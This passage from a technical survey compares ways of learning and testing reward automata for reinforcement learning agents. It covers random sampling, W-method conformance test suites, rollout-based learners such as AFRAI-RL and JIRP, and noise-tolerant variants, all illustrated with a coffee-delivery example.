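The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy under the hypothesis. When scores are 0 or 1, the first bracket is at most the probability that the truly best policy produces an undervalued sequence, and the last bracket is at most the probability that the agent's policy produces an overvalued one. Regret is therefore at most the sum of these two probabilities.

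The error rate on random sequences limits these probabilities only if the sampler draws the relevant sequences about as often as the policies produce them. If a policy produces each sequence at most r times as often as the sampler draws it, the policy's error rate can be up to r times ε. With a good policy in a predictable environment, r is very large. An agent that always takes the same route may produce the same ten labels in every episode, while the geometric sampler with four labels draws that sequence about once in 39 million draws. A check of a few hundred sequences therefore has little chance of testing that route directly. It is likely to catch an error there only if the same wrong transition also causes errors on many other sequences, as it does in the lax hypothesis.

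The strict hypothesis can do as much damage as the lax one. If the only way to the coffee machine is through the office, the strict hypothesis gives every successful delivery a score of 0. The agent then has no reason to deliver coffee, even though the hypothesis is wrong about only 3.5% of the geometric sampler's sequences. The lax hypothesis has an error rate of 17.4% but causes no regret when the plant is in a corner. The hypothesis with the lower error rate can therefore cause more regret.

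The same concern applies to learned rewards that are not automata. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study failures that appear when someone reuses a learned reward to train a new policy from scratch. They note that earlier work mostly measured the performance of agents trained alongside the reward, and that much of it never checked whether the reward captured the intended behaviour.

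One remedy is to replace some of the random sequences with a search for harmful ones. *PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) extends L* with an audit that uses tree search to look for deviations that the teacher prefers to the current hypothesis. However, its learner produces policies for games, not reward automata. Another alternative to random sampling is a systematic test suite built from the hypothesis.

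### A learner that mixes membership and preference queries

Shah and colleagues propose a learner that can make both membership and preference queries, with a penalty for each kind set by the user. It finds two automata that fit the answers so far and looks for sequences that distinguish them. From these it picks one membership query and one preference query, each chosen to rule out as many candidate automata as possible even if the answer is unhelpful. It then chooses between the two by weighing their penalties against the progress each kind has brought so far.

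This procedure narrows down the automata of a given size until one is left. It cannot rule out the need for a larger automaton, so the learner still relies on equivalence queries for that. In practice, as Shah and colleagues note, sampling or conformance testing replaces these queries.

Their main automaton experiment concerns a robot that must avoid lava, reach a recharging tile and, if it has stepped in water, dry off before recharging. The learner starts with the first two rules and has to learn the third. A program acts as the teacher. When the learner proposes a wrong automaton, the program draws a random sequence from the exact set on which the true automaton and the hypothesis disagree, so the first draw always exposes an error, however rare. The geometric sampler would take about 29 attempts on average to expose the strict coffee hypothesis.

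The results show how many questions the learner needs when someone else checks its hypotheses perfectly. A version of L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. When a membership query was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, the mixed learner needed fewer than 11 membership queries and the same two equivalence queries, but it asked more questions overall. As that weight rose, the learner made about two additional comparisons for each membership query it avoided.

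For real use, Shah and colleagues suggest a final test with further questions about sequences drawn from a test distribution, which would give a PAC guarantee like REMAP's. If the learner runs the test only once, 60 sequences are enough for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. A learner that revises its hypothesis after a failed test and repeats the test needs the increasing numbers of sequences in REMAP's table, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong hypothesis to pass.

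Comparisons may not be enough for this final test, because the preferences in this setting are looser than in REMAP. They must never rank a failure above a success, but they may rank one success above another, such as a quick delivery above a slow one. If a person says that a random sequence is worse than a known success, the sequence could be a failure or a slower success. The learner would then need a membership query to find out, which is the kind of question it was designed to avoid. About a tenth of the simulated comparisons also had no answer, because the program treated the two sequences as incomparable.

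The same proposal does more than REMAP to deal with mistakes. Some wrong answers contradict others, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The constraint solver can identify a set of answers that cannot all be true, and the learner can drop them or ask the person to correct them. The solver cannot detect a mistake that is consistent with all the other answers, but the final test might still expose it, provided that the person does not repeat the mistake.

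## Conformance tests that cover every machine up to a given size

Random sampling can miss an error that only a few sequences expose. *Conformance testing* instead uses the hypothesis to build a finite set of test sequences, called a suite. Every machine up to a stated size that behaves differently from the hypothesis disagrees with it on at least one sequence in the suite. Vasilevskii published the best-known way to build such a suite, the W-method, in 1973, and Chow (1978) developed it independently in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*.

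Chow's situation resembled that of a learner with a human teacher. He had a software design in the form of an automaton and a prose specification, but no program that could supply the right answers, so a person had to work out from the specification what should happen in each test. Chow applied the method by hand to three systems, in computer graphics, process control and telephone switching.

### Building the suite

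Each test joins three pieces:

- An *access sequence* leads from the start to one state of the hypothesis. The set P has one for every state.
- A middle part consists of any labels at all, up to k + 1 of them. The number k is the tester's guess at how many more states the true automaton has than the hypothesis.
- A suffix from a set W tells states apart. For any two states of the hypothesis, W has a suffix after which their scores differ. It also includes the empty suffix, so that the test checks the score of the state itself.

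With I for the set of labels, the suite is

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

The lax hypothesis ignores the plant. Its access sequences are the empty sequence, c and co. The empty suffix separates "delivered" from the other two states, and o separates "carrying" from "start". For k = 0, the middle part is empty or a single label, which gives five options and at most 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 tests. One of them is cpo, made of access sequence c, middle part p and suffix o. Its score is 1 under the hypothesis, but the teacher gives it 0.

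The strict hypothesis, which forbids entering the office before fetching coffee, has four states. It needs a third suffix, co, to separate "start" from "ruined", so there are at most 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 tests for k = 0. One of them, oco, exposes the error. A simpler suite that only takes every transition once, without suffixes, could miss it, because the hypothesis gives the correct score of 0 for o from the start even though that transition leads to the wrong state. Chow calls a transition to the wrong state a transfer error and shows that several test methods of the time could miss it.

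### Why passing every test is enough

Suppose the hypothesis has n states, none of them redundant, and the true automaton has at most n + k. If every test passes, the two are equivalent. A suite with this guarantee is called k-complete. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, prove it in two steps:

1. The access sequences reach n different states of the true automaton, because the suffixes tell those states apart just as they do in the hypothesis. At most k states are left. As long as any are left, at least one of them is a single label away from a state already reached. Access sequences followed by at most k labels therefore reach every state.
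2. The suffix scores of each true state match those of exactly one hypothesis state, so the two form a pair. The suite goes one label further than the first step needs, which shows that paired states lead to paired states under every label. The two start states are a pair, and paired states have the same score. The machines therefore agree on every sequence, however long.

The case k = 0 is useless to a learner that runs L*. Angluin proved in 1987 that any other machine that fits a closed and consistent table has more states than the hypothesis, so the table already provides the guarantee that the suite for k = 0 would give. In the coffee run, when the learner proposed the second-cup hypothesis, in which fetching another cup makes up for a trampled plant, its table held the answers to 23 sequences. Without duplicates, the suite for k = 0 consists of the same 23 sequences, and the wrong hypothesis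 passes them all. The suite for k = 1 includes pco, which the hypothesis fails.

The lax and second-cup hypotheses have the same access sequences and suffixes, so the counts below apply to both. The last column is for the second-cup hypothesis and its L* table.

| k | States the truth may have | Tests by the formula | Different sequences | New to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 23 | 0 |
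| 1 | 4 | 126 | 93 | 70 |
| 2 | 5 | 510 | 373 | 350 |

An agent that sees its score after every step needs fewer episodes, because a long test also covers every shorter test that it starts with. Here 10, 40 and 160 episodes would be enough.

### Labels, hidden states and the choice of k

The number of tests is at most

|P| · |W| · (1 + |I| + |I|² + … + |I|^(k+1))

With labels like REMAP's, which combine several yes/no events, each additional event doubles the number of labels. For a hypothesis with three states and two suffixes, the formula gives:

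| Yes/no events | Labels | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 438 | 3,510 |
| 5 | 32 | 198 | 6,342 | 202,950 |
| 6 | 64 | 390 | 24,966 | 1,597,830 |

Adding one more event roughly doubles the suite for k = 0, quadruples it for k = 1 and multiplies it by eight for k = 2.

A small k would keep the test suite small, but the tests can't show whether k is large enough. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why every finite suite must assume some limit on how the true machine can differ from the hypothesis. If the longest test has N labels, the true machine may agree with the hypothesis for N steps and differ afterwards. Suppose the coffee teacher forgives two steps on the plant after delivery and withdraws the reward at the third. The four-state coffee machine is then wrong, but it passes every test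 for k = 1 because none of them includes three steps on the plant after delivery.

Vaandrager and Melse also consider it unrealistic to assume that the true machine has only a few extra states, since each yes/no variable missing from the hypothesis can double the number of states. Suppose the learner has found the four coffee states, but the teacher also cares whether the agent has left a door open (label d). The true automaton may then have eight states, so the original guarantee would require k = 4. With five labels, that means up to 46,872 tests.

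Vaandrager and Melse's main result greatly reduces the number of tests needed in such cases. They prove that the W-method's guarantee, with the same tests, also holds for far larger machines, provided that every state of the true automaton lies within k labels of a state that some access sequence reaches. In the door example, each extra state is a known state plus one d, so k = 1 is enough and the suite has at most 372 tests. For a learned model of a network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the suite for k = 2 covers machines with up to 9,309 states, while the original guarantee covers only those with up to 57. This wider guarantee doesn't hold for some newer methods that use fewer tests. Vaandrager and Melse give counterexamples for three of them, H, SPY and SPYH.

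The new condition depends on how far any forgotten part of the task is from the familiar parts, which a teacher might find easier to judge than a number of states. The condition still fails for the teacher who counts to three.

### Smaller suites

Kruger and colleagues shrink test suites by leaving labels out of the middle part. In their example, the tea and espresso buttons never change the state in a learner's hypothesis about a drinks machine. Leaving those two labels out of the middle part cuts the suite for k = 2 from 112 tests to 12. The smaller suite is complete only if the remaining labels are enough to reach the hidden states.

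The lax coffee hypothesis shows the risk. Its error is that it ignores p, so a suite that leaves out every label the hypothesis ignores would never include p, and the hypothesis would pass. The general version of the method allows every label in the last two places of the middle part, so it would still test cpo.

A tester cannot check the assumption in advance, so Kruger and colleagues mix several such suites with the ordinary one and draw more often from those that have produced counterexamples. They also choose tests at random, with no fixed limit on the length of the middle part. This usually finds counterexamples sooner than working through a list, but completeness holds only in the limit. Unlike REMAP's random sequences, these tests go straight to a chosen state before the random part, which helps in tasks with many stages.

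The mixture was tested on 23 models of industrial control software with 25 to 289 states. A program simulated each system, and each run could use at most 100 million inputs. With the mixture, the learner identified 12 of the models in at least 80% of runs, compared with three for the ordinary randomised suite. On small and medium-sized models, which are closer to the size of most reward automata, the mixture improved little on the ordinary suite.

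Knowledge about errors can also shorten tests. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026), a test stops at the first error if every later output would also be an error. If the tester knows beforehand that a sequence ends in an error, the test stops just before the error. Both changes preserve completeness for systems that behave as assumed. Learning took orders of magnitude fewer interactions with strong knowledge about errors, and about one order of magnitude fewer with limited knowledge.

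In the coffee task, "ruined" is a permanent failure, but its score of 0 is also the score at the start, so the tester can't determine from the score alone that it can stop. A teacher would have to add that the episode can no longer succeed. Skipping impossible sequences eliminates more tests. If at most one of five yes/no events can happen per step, only six of the 32 labels ever occur, and the three-state hypothesis needs at most 258 tests for k = 1, down from 6,342.

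*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to derive complete test suites for non-deterministic automata and for automata with whole-number weights. Unlike reward automata, weighted automata can count deliveries without limit. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't deal with learning rewards.

### Running the tests in an uncertain environment

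*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) combines L* with conformance testing to learn a reward automaton. The agent knows how the environment responds to its actions, but not the automaton that determines its rewards. To answer a membership query, it resets the environment, tries to produce the required labels in order and records the rewards. The teacher is therefore the environment, which in the experiments is a program that holds the true automaton.

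When the table is closed and consistent, the agent builds a hypothesis and computes the best policy under it. The next step depends on a threshold θ, the average reward the agent is supposed to reach. Rens and Raskin suggest setting it from the best result of a trial phase, while Rens, Raskin and Reynouard (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, have a domain expert provide it.

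- If the hypothesis promises at least θ, the agent follows the policy until it receives a reward that contradicts the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis promises less than θ, the agent runs conformance tests to refute it.

The agent would discover the errors in the two wrong coffee hypotheses in different ways. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the only way to the coffee machine is through the office. The strict hypothesis predicts 0, so the agent runs the tests and finds oco. The lax hypothesis predicts 1, so the agent starts delivering coffee and discovers the error when it steps on a plant along the way.

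This saves many tests but leaves some errors uncorrected. If weak coffee is worth 1, strong coffee 2 and θ is 1, an agent that knows only about weak coffee never runs a test, so it never finds out about strong coffee. This is consistent with the stated aim of reaching θ rather than the best possible reward. If the threshold is too high, the agent keeps testing even a correct hypothesis, which no test can refute.

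Rens and Raskin rely on the known result that a complete test suite exists if the number of states is limited, but they do not prescribe a particular suite. The agent cannot always produce the labels a test requires, so it chooses the actions most likely to produce the test sequence and repeats them until the sequence occurs. A sequence with a probability of one half takes two episodes on average, and one that depends on a slip with a probability of 1% takes a hundred. The agent eventually observes every attainable test with probability one, so completeness also holds only with probability one, and no fixed number of episodes is certain to be enough.

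For a sequence that cannot occur, the agent gives L* an arbitrary reward. Rens and Raskin argue that this does no harm because no policy in this environment will use the value. The learned automaton is therefore correct only on sequences that can occur. For example, its transitions for a plant behind a locked door are arbitrary.

Arbitrary answers also weaken the guarantee within the environment. The proof of the W-method assumes that all the answers come from one automaton with a limited number of states, and invented answers need not fit any such automaton. The tests that matter may be unattainable too. Suppose the plant is three cells from the coffee machine and three from the office, and n, the label for "nothing of note", counts like any other label. Then the agent cannot produce cpo. The shortest sequence that exposes the lax hypothesis on that route is cnnpnno, which appears in the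 suite only from k = 4, even though the true automaton has just one more state than the hypothesis. Rens and Raskin mention that an agent that recognises uneventful steps can leave them out of the sequence. Without n, cpo is attainable again, but this remedy works only if idle steps never affect the reward.

Rens and Raskin's experiments do not test any of this, because the algorithm they implemented does no conformance testing. It looks for counterexamples only while acting on its hypothesis. In the larger task, the agent finds a treasure map, sells it or obtains equipment or a guide, and then collects and sells the treasure. Its actions failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time, depending on the setting. The agent learned the correct automaton in all ten trials at each setting.

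The agent learned the automaton mostly from membership queries. When it acted at random after forming a hypothesis, it met an average of 0.4 to 0.9 counterexamples per trial. Where the average was 0.4, at least six of the ten trials had no counterexamples, so the first hypothesis in those trials was already correct. An agent that planned its actions met 8 to 11 counterexamples per trial. In a smaller task, in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, the agent learned the correct automaton in all ten trials, in about a second each.

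### How long an attainable test may have to be

Shehab and colleagues give a limit on the length of attainable sequences, although their learner queries an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. The learner has access to how the expert acts after every history of positions. If the expert acts differently in the same position after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of the automaton. A constraint solver then searches for an automaton and a labelling of the positions that satisfy these conditions.

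They prove that it is enough to consider histories of up to

|S| · u²

steps, where |S| is the number of positions and u an upper limit on the number of automaton states. The proof runs the true and the learned automaton side by side. At each step there is a position, a true state and a learned state, which makes at most |S| · u² combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats changes nothing about where it ends. Any contradiction therefore also shows up in short histories.

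The same argument limits the length of counterexamples in Rens and Raskin's setting. On a grid with 16 positions, a three-state hypothesis and a four-state true machine give at most 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations of position and states. If any attainable sequence exposes an error, a sequence of at most 192 labels does. The ordinary suite for k = 1 has no test longer than five labels, but a complete test may need to be much longer when the environment restricts the agent's movements.

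This guarantee, like the W-method's, needs a limit on the number of states, and trying every history up to the maximum length is impractical. For a patrol task with four automaton states on a 4 × 4 grid, that length is 256 steps. At nine steps there were already 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different states. The team could tell that nine steps were enough to recover the true automaton because they already knew what it was.

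A selective version of the learner queries only pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate automata disagree, preferably pairs that split the candidates in half. On the patrol task, it started with 1,152 candidates and chose up to 250 pairs at each length. By 13 steps, 29 of its 30 runs had narrowed the candidates to the true automaton and its renamed copies. It stored 292,000 pairs. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The expert was a program that computed the best policy from the true automaton, and the learner could look up the program's exact action probabilities for any history. Nobody could supply those probabilities for a human expert.

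Even with all the necessary data, the method recovers the automaton only up to policy equivalence, where two automata are equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in the given environment.

### With a person as the teacher

For k = 1, a person teaching the coffee task would have to answer 120 new questions to confirm the final, correct hypothesis, compared with the 102 random sequences in REMAP's third check. The answers would guarantee that no machine with up to five states fits the person's wishes better, whereas the random check only bounds the error rate on sequences like those it drew. At ten seconds per answer, the 120 questions would take 20 minutes, and the 630 new questions for k = 2 would take an hour and 45 minutes.

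As in REMAP's random checks, wrong answers are a bigger problem than time. If 2% of answers are wrong and the learner never repeats a question, the correct hypothesis passes all 120 tests only 9% of the time and practically never passes all 630. Larger tasks would take too long even if every answer were right. At one input per second, without a break, a person would need three years to work through the 100 million inputs budgeted in the industrial experiments.

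There is no good way to choose k either. Chow wrote that "human judgment must be used" to estimate the number of states, usually starting from the design at hand. For a learner, that design is the hypothesis, so a teacher who overlooks what the hypothesis is missing will choose too small a k. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, call such limits "typically unrealistic" for systems whose inner workings are unknown.

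Chow describes two ways for a person to check a design. In one, the person works out the correct response to each test and then compares it with the design's response. In the other, the person sees the tests and the design's responses in a branching diagram and checks whether the responses are right. The diagram saves effort because many tests begin in the same way. However, it also encourages the tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues observed, so it is probably safer to ask for the score before showing the hypothesis's answer.

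Pellen and colleagues study a complement to test suites that needs fewer queries, in which a program checks every hypothesis against written rules. On 77 models of real protocols and controllers, this found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when the check came only after learning the full model. The method was meant to find software bugs, but a coffee teacher could apply it by stating that trampling a plant before delivery always means a score of 0. A program would find that the second-cup hypothesis breaks this rule and give pco as an example, and one membership query would settle whether the hypothesis or the rule is wrong. The strict hypothesis would pass because it breaks no prohibition, so to catch it the teacher would also have to state what the agent is allowed to do.

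## Rollouts scored by the environment: AFRAI-RL and related learners

In conformance testing, the agent has to produce sequences that it would never choose by itself. A less demanding test is to let it act according to the hypothesis for an episode, called a rollout, and check whether the rewards match the predictions. Xu and colleagues replace equivalence queries with rollouts in AFRAI-RL (active finite reward automaton inference and reinforcement learning). In their experiments, and in all the others below, a simulated environment that contains the true reward rule provides the rewards, so no person has to score the rollouts.

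### A check that never ends in "yes"

AFRAI-RL runs L* and trains an agent with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every action at every combination of position and hypothesis state. The check of a hypothesis has three steps:

1. The agent runs an episode of fixed length. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.
2. After each move, it updates its estimates. For the hypothesis state it is in, it uses the reward it has just observed. For all the other hypothesis states, it uses the reward that the hypothesis predicts there.
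3. The learner compares the observed rewards with the predicted ones. If they differ anywhere, the episode goes to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the agent runs another episode.

Only a counterexample ends this loop. If the hypothesis is correct, the loop runs forever, so the learner never confirms any hypothesis, right or wrong. The agent keeps improving its policy in the meantime, but someone else has to decide when to stop. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues ended each run after a preset number of training steps.

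### Membership queries by trial and error

As with Rens and Raskin's learner, the agent has to produce a sequence before the environment can score it. AFRAI-RL trains a second policy for this. Each membership query lists labels together with rewards, such as "c earns 0, then o earns 1", and the answer is yes or no. The learner builds a temporary automaton that pays the agent 1 whenever it produces the next label on the list. A separate set of Q-learning estimates, trained on these payments, steers the agent towards the sequence. There are three possible outcomes:

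- An episode begins with exactly these labels and rewards, so the answer is yes.
- An episode begins with the same labels but different rewards, so the answer is no.
- After 500 episodes neither has happened, so the learner provisionally answers no.

The learner keeps a list of its negative answers. If a later episode begins with one of the listed sequences, the learner changes that sequence's answer to yes and checks the table again.

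A provisional "no" can lead L* to the strict hypothesis, which wrongly gives no reward for delivering coffee if the agent entered the office before fetching it. L* never reaches this hypothesis when the answers are correct. But if the agent fails 500 times to visit the office, the coffee machine and the office again in that order (oco), the table contains no evidence that oco earns 1, and an early office visit appears to lead to a state from which no delivery is rewarded. The second policy makes this less likely because it rewards the agent for attempting that exact sequence, but it helps only with sequences that L* queries.

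The temporary automaton's rewards are also slightly inaccurate. It rewards an episode for producing the right labels in the right order even if other labels come in between, but an episode answers the query only if it begins with exactly the listed labels.

### How long an episode has to be

Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI-RL almost surely (with probability one) ends up with an automaton that is correct on all attainable sequences, and with an optimal policy, as the number of episodes grows without limit. The condition is that each episode lasts at least

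2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true automaton.

The argument comes from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a related learner, JIRP. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, every attainable sequence that fits into an episode has some chance of occurring and will eventually occur. The length condition ensures that at least one counterexample fits. To derive this condition, the proof considers only the labels. The agent could be in any of several places after a given series of labels, so the proof tracks the set of possible places, and |M| places have 2^|M| subsets. Combining these subsets with the automaton's states and one extra failure state gives a machine with up to 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states. By a standard theorem, two different machines disagree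 on some sequence shorter than their combined number of states.

The office grid in the experiments has 9 × 12 = 108 cells. For a task with five automaton states, the condition requires about 4 × 10³³ steps per episode. For the Minecraft-like grid, which has 441 cells, it requires more than 10¹³³. The episodes had 200 to 800 steps, so the theorem does not cover any of the experiments.

A much smaller bound would be enough for this part of the proof. Shehab and colleagues' loop-cutting argument implies that if both automata have five states and any attainable label sequence on this grid exposes an error, then a sequence of at most 108 × 5 × 5 = 2,700 labels also exposes one. That is still over 13 times the 200 steps allowed in the shortest office task. The runs that succeeded anyway suggest that real counterexamples are far shorter than the worst case. Neither bound limits the number of episodes.

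### Results, and what a person would have to watch

Xu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL on three office tasks, in which the agent visits marked places in a fixed order, and on two crafting tasks. The agent had a 5% chance of slipping to each side. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the last column is calculated on the assumption that every episode ran to its full length.

| Task | Steps per episode | Training steps until the policy was optimal | Episodes |
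|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 200 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Office: b, c, a, then the same again | 800 | 1,800,000 | 2,250 |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 4,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Make a hammer | 400 | 190,000 | 475 |
| Make a spear | 400 | 170,000 | 425 |

Three other learners trained for the same number of steps as AFRAI-RL. Two never reached an optimal policy, and JIRP did so only on the third office task, after 4.5 million steps. The paper says that AFRAI-RL converges at least "88.8% faster" than the others. This figure appears to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 million, which means that AFRAI-RL needed about 11% fewer steps than JIRP.

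If a person scored the rollouts instead of the environment, watching at one step per second, the first office task would take 56 hours and the third more than 1,100. With replays condensed to ten seconds per episode, the two tasks would still take about 3 and 14 hours. Much of what the person watched would be aimless wandering, since the agent starts untrained. The learner in these experiments compares rewards at every step, so a single verdict at the end of each episode would give it less information.

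### Why the agent finds some errors and not others

A small grid shows which errors rollouts reveal. The agent moves one cell at a time, never slips and prefers quick deliveries.

| office | plant | start | coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor | floor |

Under the lax hypothesis, which ignores the plant, the best plan takes four steps: right to the coffee machine, back to the start, over the plant and into the office. The hypothesis predicts a score of 1 but the environment gives 0, so the trained policy's first rollout refutes the hypothesis. If the plant stood in the lower row, the same route would never touch it and every rollout would match the prediction.

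Under the strict hypothesis, the agent fetches coffee, walks to the office through the lower row and scores 1, as predicted. To refute the hypothesis, it would have to go to the office first, then to the coffee machine and back to the office, without touching the plant. The hypothesis predicts a score of 0 for this longer trip, so an agent that follows its estimates never takes it.

The calculation for random sequences showed that regret can come from overvalued sequences that the agent's policy produces and from undervalued ones that the truly best policy produces. Rollouts sample the agent's policy, so they measure how often it produces overvalued sequences, but they give no information about the undervalued ones if the truly best policy behaves differently.

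In this grid the strict hypothesis does no harm, because a direct delivery is the best plan anyway. If the only coffee machine stood behind the office, the error would not last, because the hypothesis would predict 0 for everything and an agent with no reason to prefer any action would wander until it happened to make a delivery. Lasting harm requires a worse option for which the hypothesis still predicts a reward. Suppose a delivery through the office takes 6 steps, while another coffee machine allows a delivery in 40 steps without an early office visit. If each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 1%, the two routes are worth 0.94 and 0.67. The agent learns the long route, and every successful delivery is consistent with the hypothesis.

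Random moves can break this pattern, but slowly. Suppose the agent moves at random 10% of the time, so that each of the four directions has a 2.5% chance of being picked at random on any step. To enter the office first, the agent has to move down, left, left and up, even though its estimates favour going back towards the coffee each time.

| Behaviour in the small grid | Episodes that expose the lax hypothesis | Episodes that expose the strict hypothesis |
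|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no random moves | all | none |
| Trained policy, 10% random moves | at least 73% | fewer than one in two million |
| Random moves only | 94% | about one in 3,200 |

The last row assumes that episodes are long enough for the agent to reach both places by chance. An untrained agent wanders in much the same way, so a learner is most likely to find undervalued sequences early in training. Basic JIRP resets the agent's estimates whenever the hypothesis changes, so the agent wanders again under each new hypothesis. A faster version keeps the estimates for states that are equivalent in the old and new automata, so the agent wanders less.

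A good policy can reveal little about a task. In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) ran the shortest successful policy for a coffee task 10,000 times and built an automaton from the recordings. The automaton has no transitions for stepping on a decoration, because the policy never did so. This suited their aim of describing only what happens along the ideal route, but a learner that has to find out about decorations would learn nothing about them from these episodes.

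### Refitting, thresholds and a fixed number of rollouts

JIRP makes no membership queries. Whenever an episode contradicts the hypothesis, it stores the episode and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest automaton that fits everything stored so far. Unlike L*, it can therefore arrive at the lax hypothesis without any wrong answers. The smallest automaton that fits the data never has more states than the true one, and no hypothesis comes up twice, because each new one fits every episode that refuted an earlier one. There are finitely many automata within that size limit, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing. If the final hypothesis were wrong on an attainable sequence, a sufficiently long episode would eventually contradict it.

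Finding the smallest automaton is computationally hard (the decision problem is NP-complete). JIRP's experiments used a faster method that merges states step by step and lacks this guarantee. In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes. In a typical run, the automaton it learned differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable sequence, which is all the guarantee covers.

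Rens and colleagues later published a version of their threshold-based learner that uses random actions instead of conformance tests. If the expected reward under the hypothesis is below the expert's threshold, the agent chooses every action at random until it finds a counterexample.

They prove one guarantee for following the hypothesis's best policy and another for acting at random. An agent that follows the policy will, with probability one, either find a counterexample or earn the long-run average reward that the hypothesis predicts. The proof tracks the combination of the agent's position, the true state and the hypothesis state. The agent eventually enters a set of combinations that it never leaves. If the predicted and actual rewards can differ within that set, the agent eventually observes a mismatch. Otherwise, they are the same throughout the set. Even with this guarantee, the agent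 may miss a policy that earns more. Acting at random avoids this weakness because it finds a counterexample with probability one whenever an attainable one exists.

The threshold determines how much undervaluation can remain. In the treasure-map task, the best possible average was 9.884 and the threshold was 9, so a hypothesis that predicted an average of 9 and achieved it would have been accepted, despite being about 9% below the best. In a smaller task, the first hypothesis predicted an average below the threshold of 0.15, and random exploration soon led to the correct automaton. The agent averaged 835 membership queries and 509 counterexamples in the treasure-map task. The counterexample count is hard to reconcile with the proof, which limits the number of refuted hypotheses to the number of states in the true automaton, in this case five. The count probably includes repeats.

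Velasquez and colleagues add a rule for accepting a hypothesis, which AFRAI-RL lacks. Their check ends when it finds a counterexample, or accepts the hypothesis after a set number of episodes without one. If the policy is fixed, the PAC calculation for random sequences applies, so 60 rollouts without a mismatch give 95% confidence that the policy produces a mismatch in at most 5% of episodes. The calculation is only a rough guide during training, because the policy keeps changing, and it covers only that policy's behaviour. In the small grid, an agent trained on the strict hypothesis would pass a check of 60 rollouts, and almost certainly one of 60,000, even with 10% random moves.

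### When a mismatch is not a counterexample

All of this assumes that a wrong prediction proves the hypothesis wrong, which is not true if the reward is partly random or the agent misreads what has happened.

Velasquez and colleagues study the first case. In their example, the coffee machine malfunctions one time in ten, and the office then rejects the coffee. The same sequence of labels sometimes earns a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, so a correct automaton has to predict how often each reward occurs. Their version of L* treats two sequences as different only if the observed frequencies of some reward differ by more than chance could plausibly explain.

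This takes a lot of data. With 100,000 observations in total, the learner needs about 7,000 of each sequence to distinguish a machine that works nine times in ten from one that always works. The definition of a counterexample is also very broad, covering any sequence the agent has not met before and any sequence whose reward differs from an earlier one. Taken literally, this means even a correct hypothesis about the faulty coffee machine fails the check whenever an episode brings something new.

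*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) extends JIRP to rewards that vary within a known range, such as the price of ore on a market. A reward counts as a mismatch only if it is further from the predicted average than the noise range allows. The learner first tries to repair the hypothesis by adjusting its predicted averages, and looks for a new automaton only if that fails. With enough exploration, it converges to the correct averages, provided that the noise does not hide real differences between rewards. For example, it may be unable to separate a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1, because both fit within the widest range of noise.

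The new learner was compared with two others on a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs each. JIRP timed out on both tasks because it kept building larger automata to fit the noise. The third learner repeated each surprising episode several times and averaged the rewards. It learned more slowly than the new learner on the mining task. It got stuck on the farming task because the agent could hardly ever repeat an episode exactly, though five repetitions would have been enough. Without noise, all three did equally well.

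A known range would help little with a person's occasional mistakes. Someone who sometimes scores a failed delivery as a success gives a 1 instead of a 0, the largest error possible on that scale. A tolerance wide enough to allow that error would also allow every real mismatch.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* covers the second case, unreliable labels. Even an accurate sensor can give many false positives when the event it detects is rare. In one example, two of 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent has reached a machine is only 65%. A mismatch may therefore come from a sensor error even though the hypothesis is right.

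The learner in that work, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each automaton state. At the end of an episode, the agent finds out whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time, and the learner computes an error of

−ln(probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual outcome)

It searches for a new automaton when the average error since the last update exceeds a threshold (0.6 in the experiments), and replaces the old one only if the new one fits the stored examples better. It also requires a minimum number of episodes between updates.

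Because the learner averages error over episodes, it tolerates both false alarms and rare real errors. Suppose a hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 95% in nine episodes out of ten and 1% in the tenth. The average error is 0.51, so the learner keeps the hypothesis. The learner would quickly reject the lax hypothesis in the small grid, where every greedy delivery fails, but an agent that steps on a plant in only one delivery in ten might never trigger an update.

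The Prob-IRM paper also notes that episodes from a trained policy "concentrate on near-optimal paths and lack diversity". Prob-IRM therefore generates additional examples from the current automaton and gives them a quarter of the weight of real ones. This preserves knowledge about situations that the agent no longer meets, but also mistakes, because an example generated from the strict hypothesis would again show an early office visit as a failure.

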